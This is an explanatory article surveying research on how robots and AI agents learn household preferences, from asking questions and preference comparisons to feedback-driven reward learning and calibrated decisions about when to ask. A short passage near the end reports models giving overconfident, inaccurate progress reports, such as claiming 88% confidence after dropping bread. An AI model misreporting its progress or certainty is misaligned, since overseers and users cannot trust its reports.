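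The email task showed why people's own descriptions are weak evidence. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted a ".edu" address when shown one. Predictions based on the written descriptions were slightly worse than those made with no information about the user, although the difference may have been noise. A household user who says that everything goes in the fridge may likewise not be thinking of honey. Asking about a particular jar would reveal the exception, but little about the rest of the shopping.

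### Training an agent to ask: ADAPT

Kitchen work requires many such decisions in a row. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) uses a text-based simulation in which an agent prepares breakfast for users with unstated preferences. It has 8 tasks, such as making an omelette, and 16 simulated users. A simulated user is a language model or program that plays the user in an experiment. Here, a language model answers the agent's questions from a list of about 14 preferences per user, such as non-dairy milk, or cereal in the bowl before the milk. Five or six of these apply to a typical task. Small programs check the agent's actions against each preference.

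The researchers' training method, Reflection-DPO, uses two copies of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. The teacher can read the user's preferences, and the student can't. The teacher never needs to ask anything, so a student that merely copied it would learn to act as if it knew things it did not. The method deals with this as follows:

1. The student attempts the tasks with simulated users. At each step, the teacher names the action it would take instead. Where the two agree, there is nothing to learn and the step is skipped.
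2. Where they differ, the student receives both actions and writes a question that might have helped it to predict the teacher's. If the teacher put almonds on the cereal, the question might be about toppings.
3. The researchers measure the question's usefulness as P(teacher's action | question, history) − P(teacher's action | history), using the student's own probabilities. If the gain exceeds a threshold, the question becomes the recommended output for that step.
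4. If the question fails, the teacher's action becomes the recommended output, provided the student already finds it reasonably likely. Otherwise the researchers discard the step, because the student lacked some information and the question did not recover it. (When the student already rates the teacher's action above its own, they use that action without testing a question.)
5. Training then makes the recommended output more probable and the student's original action less so. The technique for this is called direct preference optimization, or DPO.

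The results below are for users who were not part of the student's training. The score is the share of applicable preferences that the agent satisfied. A preference about tea, for example, counts as violated if the agent never makes the tea.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
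| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, given the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Reflection-DPO beat the leading baseline, ReAct, by 6.1 percentage points, but asked seven more questions per breakfast. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model writes out a thought before each action. The gain per question shrinks as agents ask more. The untrained model asked 2.3 questions and gained about 2.5 points per question over never asking. Reflection-DPO's additional questions brought about 1.2 points each, and going from there to a question before every action brought about 0.6 points per extra question. These figures are rough because the agents differ in more than how often they ask.

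Many of the extra questions were poor. The agent that asked before every action asked, for example, whether the stove was on medium heat, which it could have checked itself. Reflection-DPO asked more sensible questions, but typically four or five more than there were relevant preferences. Its training did not penalise questions, and the simulated user did not get annoyed by them as a person might.

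The teacher knew every preference and still failed on 34.5% of them, for instance by toasting the bread, fetching the butter and forgetting to spread it. Even if asking revealed every preference, Reflection-DPO would therefore gain about 23 percentage points at most, unless the model also became better at carrying out a long plan. Without the reflection step, a student trained directly on the teacher's actions asked about one question per task and satisfied only 16.5% of preferences, fewer than the agent that never asked.

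### Turning the answers into rules: CLIPR

ADAPT's agent doesn't remember earlier breakfasts, so it would ask about the milk again the next day. Hyk and Saisubramanian's method, CLIPR, turns the answers into preference rules that the agent can reuse.

CLIPR starts with about ten example requests and the actions available for each, but not the user's choices. A language model lists the preference dimensions that distinguish the actions and that the conversation hasn't yet covered, then asks the user about one of them. It repeats this until it judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit, which was ten exchanges in the main experiments. It then writes a numbered list of rules. Letting the model decide when to stop is a weak point because language models readily make assumptions.

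The researchers' example shows both the risk and the advantage of writing rules down. A user asked the agent to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the resulting rule banned caffeinated drinks "after lunch". Someone who eats lunch at noon would get no coffee at 1 pm. But the user can read the rule and see the error, which would be harder if the agent only kept the conversation and reinterpreted it each time.

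After this first conversation, CLIPR monitors how often the user accepts its decisions. It investigates if the acceptance rate in the latest batch falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its past average. With an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, it investigates below 65%. It also investigates at the start, before it has a history to compare with. A language model then decides whether a gap in the rules could be the cause, asks the user about it if necessary, and drafts a revision. CLIPR adopts the revision only if it does at least as well as the current rules on decisions the user has already judged.

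The researchers compared CLIPR with several other methods, including TidyBot, GATE and CIPHER. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER for writing assistants. CIPHER learns from users' edits without asking questions. When a user rewrites a summary as bullet points, a language model describes the preference that would explain the edit and stores it with the context. For a new document, CIPHER retrieves the descriptions from the most similar past contexts and merges them. In tests with a simulated user, its drafts needed less editing than those of the methods it was compared with. Some newer agents combine such corrections with questions.

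The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the user's preferences, averaged over four language models.

| Dataset | CLIPR | TidyBot | GATE | CIPHER | No preference information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiK (ambiguous kitchen requests) | 83.3 | 75.3 | 64.0 | 72.8 | 50.3 |
| Housekeep (where objects belong) | 47.8 | 35.5 | 33.8 | 44.4 | 28.0 |
| Mobile Manipulation (which object to fetch) | 67.1 | 31.0 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 30.8 |

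(CIPHER's figures are for the better of two versions.) The benefit of asking questions is clearest in the last dataset, where users rank the items in each of ten categories, for example Coke above Pepsi above Sprite. TidyBot, which learns from labelled examples, did no better there than a model with no information about the user. Eleven examples spread over ten categories probably reveal a few favourites but not the whole ranking, which a user can state in one sentence.

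On Housekeep, CLIPR was right less than half the time, and its lead over CIPHER was small compared with the variation between language models. However, it made up to 96% fewer calls to the language model than CIPHER did.

CLIPR outperformed GATE, and Hyk and Saisubramanian take this as evidence that written rules work better than a raw transcript. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding, from experiments with demonstrations, that it helps to state a preference before planning. But CLIPR also received feedback on each decision and could revise its rules in response, while GATE had only the conversation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the written rules.

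The CLIPR paper also tested misleading answers, using a simulated user that contradicted its true preferences whenever CLIPR asked a follow-up question. CLIPR checks such answers against the user's verdicts on its decisions, which remained truthful in this test. It adopted 2 of 14 proposed revisions on AmbiK, 5 of 13 on Housekeep and 1 of 6 on Mobile Manipulation, and was more accurate than a version without the check by about 6, 2 and 11 percentage points, respectively. Because the check depends on those verdicts, it can't catch a false rule about a situation that has not yet come up.

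In a separate test, CLIPR started with rules that were the opposite of the user's preferences. Its feedback loop, which again received truthful verdicts, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

### The study with 30 people

Hyk and Saisubramanian then had 30 people, aged 18 to 30, use CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER in random order. CLIPR and GATE could ask up to five opening questions about kitchen preferences. The researchers tested each method on 14 decisions similar to the examples and 41 that differed from them, such as decisions that involved new objects or had nothing to do with kitchens.

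| Decisions | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Different from the examples | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

CLIPR's lead was statistically significant on the similar decisions. On the other decisions, CLIPR was significantly ahead of CIPHER but not of GATE. Participants rated CLIPR less effortful and less frustrating.

The researchers used a fixed preference profile for all three methods, which made the comparison fairer because nobody's tastes could shift between one method and the next. Since the preferences were known in advance, the accuracy figures show that the methods could recover them from conversations with real people, who phrase things less predictably than a language model does, but not that the methods would discover what those people want in their own kitchens. The finding that 96.7% of participants agreed that CLIPR's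 rules represented their preferences accurately has the same limitation.

### Keeping several goals in play

CLIPR assumes that the user has stable preferences to report, but people often work out what they want as they talk. Someone might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and add "no dairy" only when a question reminds them of a guest. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, argue that language models handle such conversations badly because they settle on one interpretation early and fail to recover. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test of ten models in which all tended to ask too little, and the problem worsened as the dialogue went on.

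Ma and colleagues start from the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a person and a robot work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is. Their version allows a changing set of goals written in ordinary language, whereas the usual versions assume a single fixed goal from a predefined list. Their method, GOOD, uses a language model to track the set. After each round of conversation, the model proposes new sets of candidate goals, including some the user has not mentioned, drops the least likely and ranks the rest. The agent then acts on the likely ones or talks further with the user about the doubtful ones.

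In one version, the language model ranks candidate sets by comparing two at a time and picking the likelier, given the dialogue. A win adds two points to a candidate's win score *α*, a loss adds two to its loss score *β*, and a tie adds one to both candidates' win scores or both loss scores. GOOD estimates a candidate's strength as *α* / (*α* + *β*) and acts only if this estimate is high enough and its variance is low enough. A candidate with *α* = 24 and *β* = 8 has the same estimated strength, 0.75, as one with *α* = 6 and *β* = 2, but only about a quarter of the variance.

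That variance is an odd measure of uncertainty because it falls when the language model makes more comparisons, even if the user has said nothing new. It measures how consistently the model's comparisons favor one interpretation, which may still be wrong.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct answer was among the candidates, the tournament always ranked it first, while a model asked directly for the most likely candidate picked it about 60% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, every method got about a third of the questions right. Considering several possible goals therefore helps only if the right one is among them.

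In the full tests, which covered shopping, programming and a simulated household robot, at least one version of GOOD equalled or beat agents that relied on the conversation or a summary of it. The differences were larger for the robot than for shopping, where many different baskets would have satisfied the user. Language models played the users and did most of the judging. In a small check, human raters ranked the methods similarly to the language models.

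### What questions cost the user

A simulated user can answer 22 questions over breakfast without being burdened. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied the burden on real people. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with a household robot. When the user handles a mug, a language model identifies what the robot might later have to do with the mug and what information it would need, such as who owns it. For each piece of information, the model generates two possible answers and predicts how each would change the robot's actions. The system discards information it already has, scores the remaining items by their relevance to the current activity and their usefulness for future help, multiplies the two scores, and asks about the item with the highest result.

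Eighteen people tidied household objects in a laboratory set up as a home. Each tried three ways of teaching the robot: deciding for themselves what to teach it, answering its questions after tidying, and answering its questions while tidying. The figures are average ratings from 1 to 7, where higher means more burdensome.

| Burden | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
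|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling how they had handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

Overall workload hardly differed, but it came from different sources. When the robot asked the questions, people no longer had to guess what it needed to know. One participant said they would not have thought to mention what they used their laptop for. Asking during the task also spared people the effort of remembering what they had done. In the other arrangement, they answered a batch of questions away from the table, so the delay may not fully explain the difference. The evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive was weak, since the overall difference in interruption scores was not statistically significant.

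Of the 18 participants, eleven most preferred to be asked questions during the task, five preferred to be asked afterwards, and two preferred to do the teaching themselves. Some liked chatting as they worked. Others had moved on to the next object while the robot was still asking about the last one, partly because the system was slow. When the robot replied only that it had remembered the answer, one participant objected, "I don't know what you remembered." Hu and colleagues did not measure whether what the robot learned was correct, so the study can't show which arrangement helps it learn most.

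Another way to reduce the burden is to learn from ordinary behaviour first and ask a single question at the end. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) applies this to a different sort of preference, namely which tasks a person wants to hand over. The system watches what the user does alone and what they ask the robot to do, and rates each task on 15 demands such as reaching overhead, bending and lifting. A simple statistical model learns which demands go with requests for help. When the user makes a vague request, the system generates candidate tasks and scores each one by multiplying its relevance to the situation by the probability that this user would want help with it. It then offers the highest-scoring tasks as questions, such as "Do you want me to bring you a cup?"

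In the main test, users always made the same request, "help me with the laundry", but their earlier behaviour differed. The robot most often offered to fetch a garment from the top of the dryer for someone who had asked for help with high objects, pick up a sock for someone who avoided bending, and bring the detergent for someone who avoided heavy lifting. At least one of its top two suggestions fitted both the person and the job in 29 of 30 trials. When the robot had no model of the user, neither suggestion fitted the person's pattern in 7 of the 10 trials for high objects and 6 of the 10 for lifting.

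The researchers staged the videos so that each user had one clear pattern, and they have not yet run a study with outside users. Their system saves the user effort but took about a minute on average to come up with its suggestions. A faster setting cut this to a little over 20 seconds, but the number of successful trials fell from 29 to 25.

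## Learning how the user wants the robot to move

A user can say in one word whether they want a hot or cold drink, but describing how the robot should carry it is much harder. The robot has to turn "carefully" into a speed, a height, a tilt and a distance from the laptop at every point along the path. Few people could supply those numbers, but most can watch two movements and say which they prefer, and many learning methods rely on this ability.

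### What one choice tells the robot

Suppose a robot shows its user two ways of carrying a full cup of coffee across a desk. Movement A curves slowly around a laptop, while movement B passes straight over it and arrives sooner. The robot has two candidate reward functions and assigns them equal probability. The first mostly rewards distance from the laptop and scores A two points above B. The second mostly rewards speed and scores A one point below B.

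The user picks A. To learn from this, the robot needs to know how probable the choice was under each reward function. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in reward. It equals 50% when the two movements have the same reward and approaches 100% as A's advantage grows.

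- Under the first reward function, the difference is +2, so the user had a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88 of picking A.
- Under the second, the difference is −1, so the probability was 1 / (1 + e^1) ≈ 0.27.

By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in the first reward function rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77. A second, independent choice that favored it just as strongly would raise the belief to 0.91.

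People sometimes misjudge a movement or click the wrong button, so the model doesn't rule out the second reward function after one choice. Many versions multiply the difference in reward by a number representing how reliably the user chooses. If the robot sets this number to 3, the same choice raises its belief in the first reward function to 0.95, but if it sets the number to 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.57. A robot that overestimates its user's consistency will therefore become overconfident.

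The formula also uses only the difference between the two scores, so comparisons can rank movements without showing whether any of them is good enough. For example, the user who picked A may think that both movements went too close to the laptop.

### Why the classical method needs so many choices

In the example, the robot only had to distinguish between two reward functions. In the classical method, engineers train a neural network to act as the reward function, adjusting it until people's choices become probable under the Bradley–Terry model. The network starts with no information about what a laptop is or why spills matter. As the robot practises to earn a higher score, it also starts to move in new ways, and people have to compare those movements too. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 10,000 comparisons for a task as simple as pressing a button.

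Engineers can reduce this number by choosing a few features in advance. A feature is a measurable property of a movement, such as its duration or its average distance from the laptop. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features, and the robot has to learn only the weights. But if the engineers leave out distance from the laptop, the robot can't learn how much that distance matters to the user, however many comparisons it receives.

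Language models offer a way around both problems because they start with some knowledge of what people usually care about. Yu and colleagues use one to write the reward function itself, as computer code. Their method, in-context preference learning or ICPL, works as follows:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and part of the simulator's code, and writes six reward functions.
2. A simulated robot trains under each one, which produces six videos.
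3. A person picks the best and worst videos.
4. The model receives the code behind both, along with a record of how the parts of the reward changed during training, and writes six new reward functions.

"In-context" means that the language model learns only from its prompt, with no change to its weights. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49.

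The table shows each approach's best score on three simulated tasks. The older methods received up to 15,000 comparisons. A program used the task's true score to choose the videos for the fourth column, and volunteers chose them for the last column.

| Task | Older methods | Language model with no feedback | ICPL, program chooses | ICPL, people choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged running | 9.36 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
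| Humanoid running | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Turning an object in a robotic hand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |

ICPL needs fewer comparisons, but the third column shows that much of the reduction did not come from learning about anyone's preferences. Before receiving any choices, the language model wrote reward functions that matched or beat the older methods. Over five tasks, people's choices then improved the scores by 18% on average, compared with 27% for the program's error-free choices. On humanoid running, people's choices added 1%. The model evidently already had a good deal of information about how to reward running, but it would have less about how a particular person likes their coffee carried.

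In a test that came closer to a preference about how a robot moves, Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps "like a real human", a quality with no obvious way to score it. Early versions lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. After several rounds of feedback, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Most of 20 volunteers preferred this result to what the language model produced without feedback. The choices did steer the movement, though towards something most people would recognise. The full process took up to a day of computing because the robot had to train again under every new reward function, so a user at home could not expect to see the effect of a choice straight away.

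### Starting from the user's own words

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, combine comparisons with what the user has already said. Their reward function is a weighted sum of concepts with ordinary names. For a simulated household robot, the concepts include keeping away from furniture and not putting things on the stove. A language model reads the user's instruction and proposes a set of weights. It does this several times, with some randomness, and the spread of its answers becomes the prior. Comparisons then update the prior through the Bradley–Terry model:

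P(weights | choices, words) ∝ P(choices | weights) × P(weights | words)

Like a preference rule, the weights are open to the user's inspection.

After five comparisons in the simulated home, a method that used comparisons alone predicted 82% of a simulated user's further choices. MAPLE predicted 92% with Mistral-7B, a small open model. With GPT-4o-mini, it predicted 83%, about the same as comparisons alone, but its behaviour incurred nearly three times the penalty under the user's true preferences. For some instructions, GPT-4o-mini had inferred badly wrong weights. The robot plans using these weights, so a few bad sets can make its behaviour much worse even if it predicts choices well on average.

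Further comparisons may not correct such an error quickly. In MAPLE's tests, the balance among the weights hardly changed as more comparisons were added. The comparisons mainly changed the overall size of the weights, which determines how confidently the robot predicts each choice. This is worrying only when the language model has misunderstood the user. The models in these tests date from 2024, and current ones probably misread fewer instructions.

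MAPLE also chooses which pairs to show. It ranks them by how uncertain its prediction of the user's answer is, but this favours pairs that the user finds hard to tell apart. In a second set of tests, on planning car routes, a simulated user could answer about 64% of randomly chosen pairs but only 43% of those with the most uncertain predictions. Mahmud and colleagues therefore had a language model read the user's earlier comments on difficult questions and skip pairs that looked unanswerable. The simulated user could then answer 58%.

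### Letting a model make the comparisons

Another way to reduce the user's work is to have a vision-language model, which relates images to text, choose the better of two movements. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that scores each video frame by how well it matches a description such as "open the door". The movement with the higher total counts as the better one, and a separate network learns a reward function from these comparisons.

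The model's choices were too unreliable to use alone. Robots trained on them made no meaningful progress, even when the researchers tried to filter out the errors, because the filter compared each choice with the predictions of a reward network that had itself learned from bad choices. The full system addressed this by adding human labels. It kept choices that matched the reward network's predictions, reversed those that strongly contradicted them, and sent some of the doubtful ones in between to a person. It also used the person's answers to adjust the vision-language model. On five simulated tasks with doors, drawers and windows, the system matched an established method while using 1,000 human labels instead of 2,000. When it started with a model already adjusted for a related task, 500 were enough.

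Newer models judge robot videos much better. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on more than a million recordings, using comparisons that didn't require people to pick the better video. A successful attempt ranks above a failed one, a video of the requested task ranks above a video of a different task, and a video that runs forwards ranks above one that reverses partway. Robots that learned with the model's help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative.

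All three rules concern whether the robot does the task, not how a particular person wants it done. The researchers also reduced every video to eight frames to keep the model from using a video's length as a sign of quality, so a slow movement and a fast one along the same path look much alike. Models of this kind can make comparisons for the user about whether the cup arrived, but the user still has to answer questions about how it should move.

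### From the laptop to everything electronic

Users sometimes correct a robot without waiting to be offered a choice, for example by saying "Don't spill on the laptop!" when they see it moving coffee toward one. Such a remark gives the robot more information than a comparison would, because it names the feature that matters and hints at the reason. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University that uses these remarks to change the robot's list of features, then uses demonstrations to set the features' weights.

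When the user corrects the robot, a language model can make three kinds of edit:

- **Add** a feature if the list contains nothing that explains the correction, such as distance from the laptop.
- **Generalise** a feature to fit the reason behind the correction, for example by replacing distance from the laptop with distance from electronic devices.
- **Mask**, or remove, a feature that no longer matters, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

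In Chu (2026), *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*, Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, explains the second step. Language models have been trained on many accounts of people dropping phones in water or spilling coffee on computers, so they associate liquids with broken devices.

The paper follows one robot through five scenes to show why a system needs all three edits. At first there is only a bowl on the table, and the user wrongly thinks it matters and tells the robot to go near it. A laptop appears, and the user asks the robot not to spill coffee on it. When the bowl is beside the laptop, the two features conflict until the user tells the robot to ignore the bowl. In the fourth scene, a phone lies next to the laptop. The robot avoids both, and the user is satisfied. But phones aren't on the robot's list, and it avoided this one only because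 it was next to the laptop. When someone removes the laptop, the robot carries the coffee towards the phone. The user has to object again before FLEX generalises to electronics.

Chu says the robot avoids a nearby phone after being told only about the laptop. FLEX can do this, but the example shows that it may need a second correction.

In seven small grid-world tests, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst. The systems it was compared with scored as low as 0.43 on tests that needed an edit they could not make. The language model made the wrong edit in 8.6% of adding trials, 5.7% of generalising trials and 3.8% of masking trials. If these errors were independent, about 17% of corrections would involve at least one wrong edit, though not every wrong edit leads to bad behaviour.

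Twelve people then typed corrections to a simulated arm, and rated FLEX higher for understanding their intent than two systems that could only add or only remove features. However, the researchers chose the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from all electronics, and showed each participant the movement to teach. Generalising was therefore always right, and the study can't show how often it would be right for people's own preferences.

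That inference could be wrong. Suppose the user wants the coffee placed on an electric mug warmer on the same desk. FLEX generalises using labels attached to each object, and "electronic" fits the warmer as well as the phone. Or the user may want the arm away from the laptop because it is blocking the camera during a video call, not because of the risk of a spill. The researchers acknowledge that relying on a language model's common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences.

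As with cutting the apple, it also matters how bad each mistake would be. Suppose passing close to the phone carries a 5% chance of a spill, and a spill would be 100 times as bad for the user as a detour if they care about the phone. The detour is then worthwhile if the robot thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the user cares. A broad reading of "don't spill on the laptop" is therefore a sensible default for objects the robot can easily avoid, but not for the mug warmer, because the robot can't deliver the coffee without going near it.

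FLEX cannot make this calculation because the language model answers yes or no to each edit without recording how uncertain each answer is. Once "laptop" has become "electronics", one weight covers every device, so a demonstration can't teach the robot to avoid the phone but approach the warmer. None of the three edits can narrow the feature again, so the user would have to make another remark that led FLEX to add a separate feature for the warmer. FLEX also doesn't learn from remarks about degree. If the user asks the robot to stay *even further* from the laptop, FLEX changes nothing, because the list of features already covers the laptop and only demonstrations change the weight.

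### When "better" means several things

The user's choice between the two coffee movements can also mislead the robot if they care about both the laptop and speed. Suppose A is 2 points better for the laptop and B is 1 point better for speed, so that A is 1 point better overall. The user will pick A 73% of the time. The other 27% of the time they will pick B, and the robot will take this as evidence that they don't mind coffee passing over the laptop. If asked about each quality separately, the same user would choose A as safer 88% of the time and B as faster 73% of the time, and neither answer would mislead the robot about the other quality.

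*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects answers of this second kind. Annotators watch two videos, name the qualities on which they differ, and say which video is better on each. In one task, a robot had to move toast to a plate with a spatula. One attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Annotators struggle to say which is better overall but can easily judge hygiene and success separately. For the toast task, they compared 295 pairs of videos and made 1,477 judgements, using 41 different labels for the qualities. Each judgement was about 50% faster than an overall choice because annotators could make several after watching the same two videos.

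A single network learns the reward for every quality. It takes a video and a label such as "speed" and outputs a score. The researchers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, one label at a time. Because the labels are ordinary words, the network can treat "fast" and "efficient" as related. The researchers then train the robot's controller on all the recorded movements, good and bad, each tagged with its scores. To get a fast and careful movement, they give the controller high target scores for speed and care.

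On four tasks with a real robot arm, including folding shorts and setting a table, this approach beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. Robots that learned only from success and failure put the plates in the right places but often dropped them. The evidence from simulation is more mixed. On a task of moving two objects into containers, the robot succeeded 84% of the time with this approach and 79% of the time when it learned from the same number of overall choices, a difference within the margin of error.

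Keeping the qualities separate also let the robot combine them in new ways. In a simulated task, the recordings showed fast and slow placements on a left-hand peg but only slow ones on the right. When the researchers requested a fast placement on the right, the controller produced one faster than any in the recordings. They could also switch it back to the left peg without retraining by changing the requested scores. In a shared household, such a robot could in principle move quickly for one person and gently for another.

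An overall choice gives some information about how the user trades speed against care, but separate judgements of each quality give none, so whoever sets the requested scores must decide how brisk and how gentle the robot should be. Torne and colleagues leave the automatic choice of those scores to future work. The controller is also limited to the qualities it was trained on. If a user cares about something else, such as noise, the engineers would need to collect new judgements and retrain it.

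### Carrying out a preference the user has stated

The methods so far concern finding out what the user wants. A robot that knows may still be unable to do it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, tested this by putting the preference in the instruction, so that the robot had nothing to infer. Their benchmark contains 312 simulated tasks, some with no preference for comparison, and 37 preferences:

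- 8 concern motion, such as speeding up, moving higher or keeping away from the stove.
- 14 concern how the robot handles an object, such as picking up a mug by its handle or pushing something instead of lifting it.
- 15 concern which object or place to choose, such as preferring red objects or using the upper drawer for food.

Each attempt gets a satisfaction mark of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, which counts as 0 if the robot fails the task. The researchers first tested six vision-language-action models without any training on preferences. The strongest, π0.5, completed 97.5% of the motion tasks but scored only 24.4% for satisfaction. It completed all the handling tasks and scored 25.0%. Both scores work out to an average of ¼ per completed task. The robot did the task in its usual way and largely ignored the rest of the user's instruction.

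The researchers then trained π0.5 further on demonstrations that followed the preferences, and tested it on the training layouts and on new ones. The figures are satisfaction scores.

| Preference | Before training | After training | After training, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 24.4% | 85.4% | 43.4% |
| Handling | 25.0% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Choice of object or place | 19.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |

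Training clearly helps, but nearly all of the benefit for handling and choice of object disappears when the furniture is moved. The score before training comes from the original layouts, so the last column is not a strict before-and-after comparison. The network seems to have learned what to do in a particular scene more than what the words of the preference mean.

More demonstrations helped in familiar scenes and in new layouts, but much less when both the layout and the task were new. With the total fixed at about 2,250, spreading the demonstrations over five layouts worked better than concentrating them on two. Adding demonstrations of the same tasks without the preference also helped, even with no new layouts. If every recording in one kitchen shows the robot holding the mug by its handle, the network can learn to associate the grip with the kitchen. Recordings with and without the preference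 differ only in what the user asked for, which probably helps the network associate the grip with the request instead.

These quantities far exceed the three demonstrations from which a language-model planner can often infer a preference. No user will record thousands of movements, so a manufacturer would have to train common preferences into the network beforehand and let users select them in words. This training can also make the robot worse at ordinary tasks. When the researchers trained the network on standard tasks first and on preferences afterwards, it completed only 52% of tasks given without a preference. Mixing the two kinds of data raised this to 91%, but satisfaction with motion preferences fell to 66%, compared with 85% for the network trained on preferences alone.

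Users also have more than one preference at a time. After learning two preferences separately, the robot satisfied both together in 25% of attempts. It did worse at separating a combined pair. After learning the pair together and one of the preferences alone, it never satisfied the other preference on its own, although it completed 37.5% of the tasks.

Preferences can also conflict. When Li and colleagues gave the robot two incompatible preferences and accepted either, satisfaction fell from 63% to 48%. When a preference was incompatible with the task, they wanted the robot to put the task first. It completed the task in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference in 29.2% and did neither in 37.5%. These percentages could come from as few as 24 attempts, so the small gap between completing the task and following the preference means little. The 37.5% matters more, because in those attempts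 the robot didn't resolve the conflict either way. The robot can't ask questions in this benchmark, so it couldn't find out from the user which instruction mattered more.

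## Deciding whether to act, ask or hold back

Once an agent has guessed what its user wants, it can act on the guess, ask the user first, or leave things as they are. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much a mistake would matter.

Suppose a robot is clearing a desk and finds a sheet of paper covered in scribbles. The robot is 60% sure that the user wants the sheet thrown away. Throwing it away is worth 10 points if the robot is right and −20 if the user needed it. Leaving it on the desk is worth 0.

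- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Checking first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, minus the cost of asking.

If the robot is 95% sure, acting is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5 and checking is worth 9.5. Checking would still be better if it had no downside, but its advantage has shrunk from eight points to one.

If a question takes 2 points from the user, the robot should act when it is more than 90% sure, ask when it is between 20% and 90% sure, and leave the paper alone when it is less than 20% sure. These thresholds depend on how much is at stake. If the robot were only going to put the paper in a tray, a mistake might lose the user 2 points instead of 20, and asking would never be worth the interruption.

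The calculation works only if the robot's probabilities are accurate. Suppose it is 95% sure of many such guesses, but only 80% of them are right. It acts each time because it expects 8.5 points from acting and 7.5 from asking. In fact, acting earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 points on average, and asking would have earned 6.

### Why a model's stated confidence is not enough

An agent is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The simplest way to gauge a language model's confidence is to ask it, but its answer is generated text like any other. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that training teaches a model how people talk about being sure, which is different from how often they are right. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*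 (2026), models contain a fairly accurate internal signal of whether their answers are correct, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it.

Models vary widely in how closely their stated confidence matches their results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It scored each model by the average squared gap between its stated probability and the result, which was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed at random and always reported 25% would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about as good as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser.

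*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 100 simulated household tasks, adding mishaps such as dropped objects. The models had to report how the task was going and how sure they were, and all eight were generally overconfident. In one case, the robot dropped a piece of bread it was meant to eat. The model inferred from the empty hand that the bread was gone and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was visible on the floor.

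The models' confidence was still informative, because it tended to be higher for correct reports than for incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues also fitted a simple curve that adjusted each model's stated confidence using how often it had been right on other tasks. This reduced the calibration error for every model and every type of report. Engineers can therefore use a model's confidence if they first compare it with the model's past accuracy. Conformal prediction is one way to make that comparison, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee.

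### How conformal prediction decides when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots with language-model planners. In its system, KnowNo, the language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here". The model then answers this multiple-choice question, and the software records the probability the model assigns to each letter.

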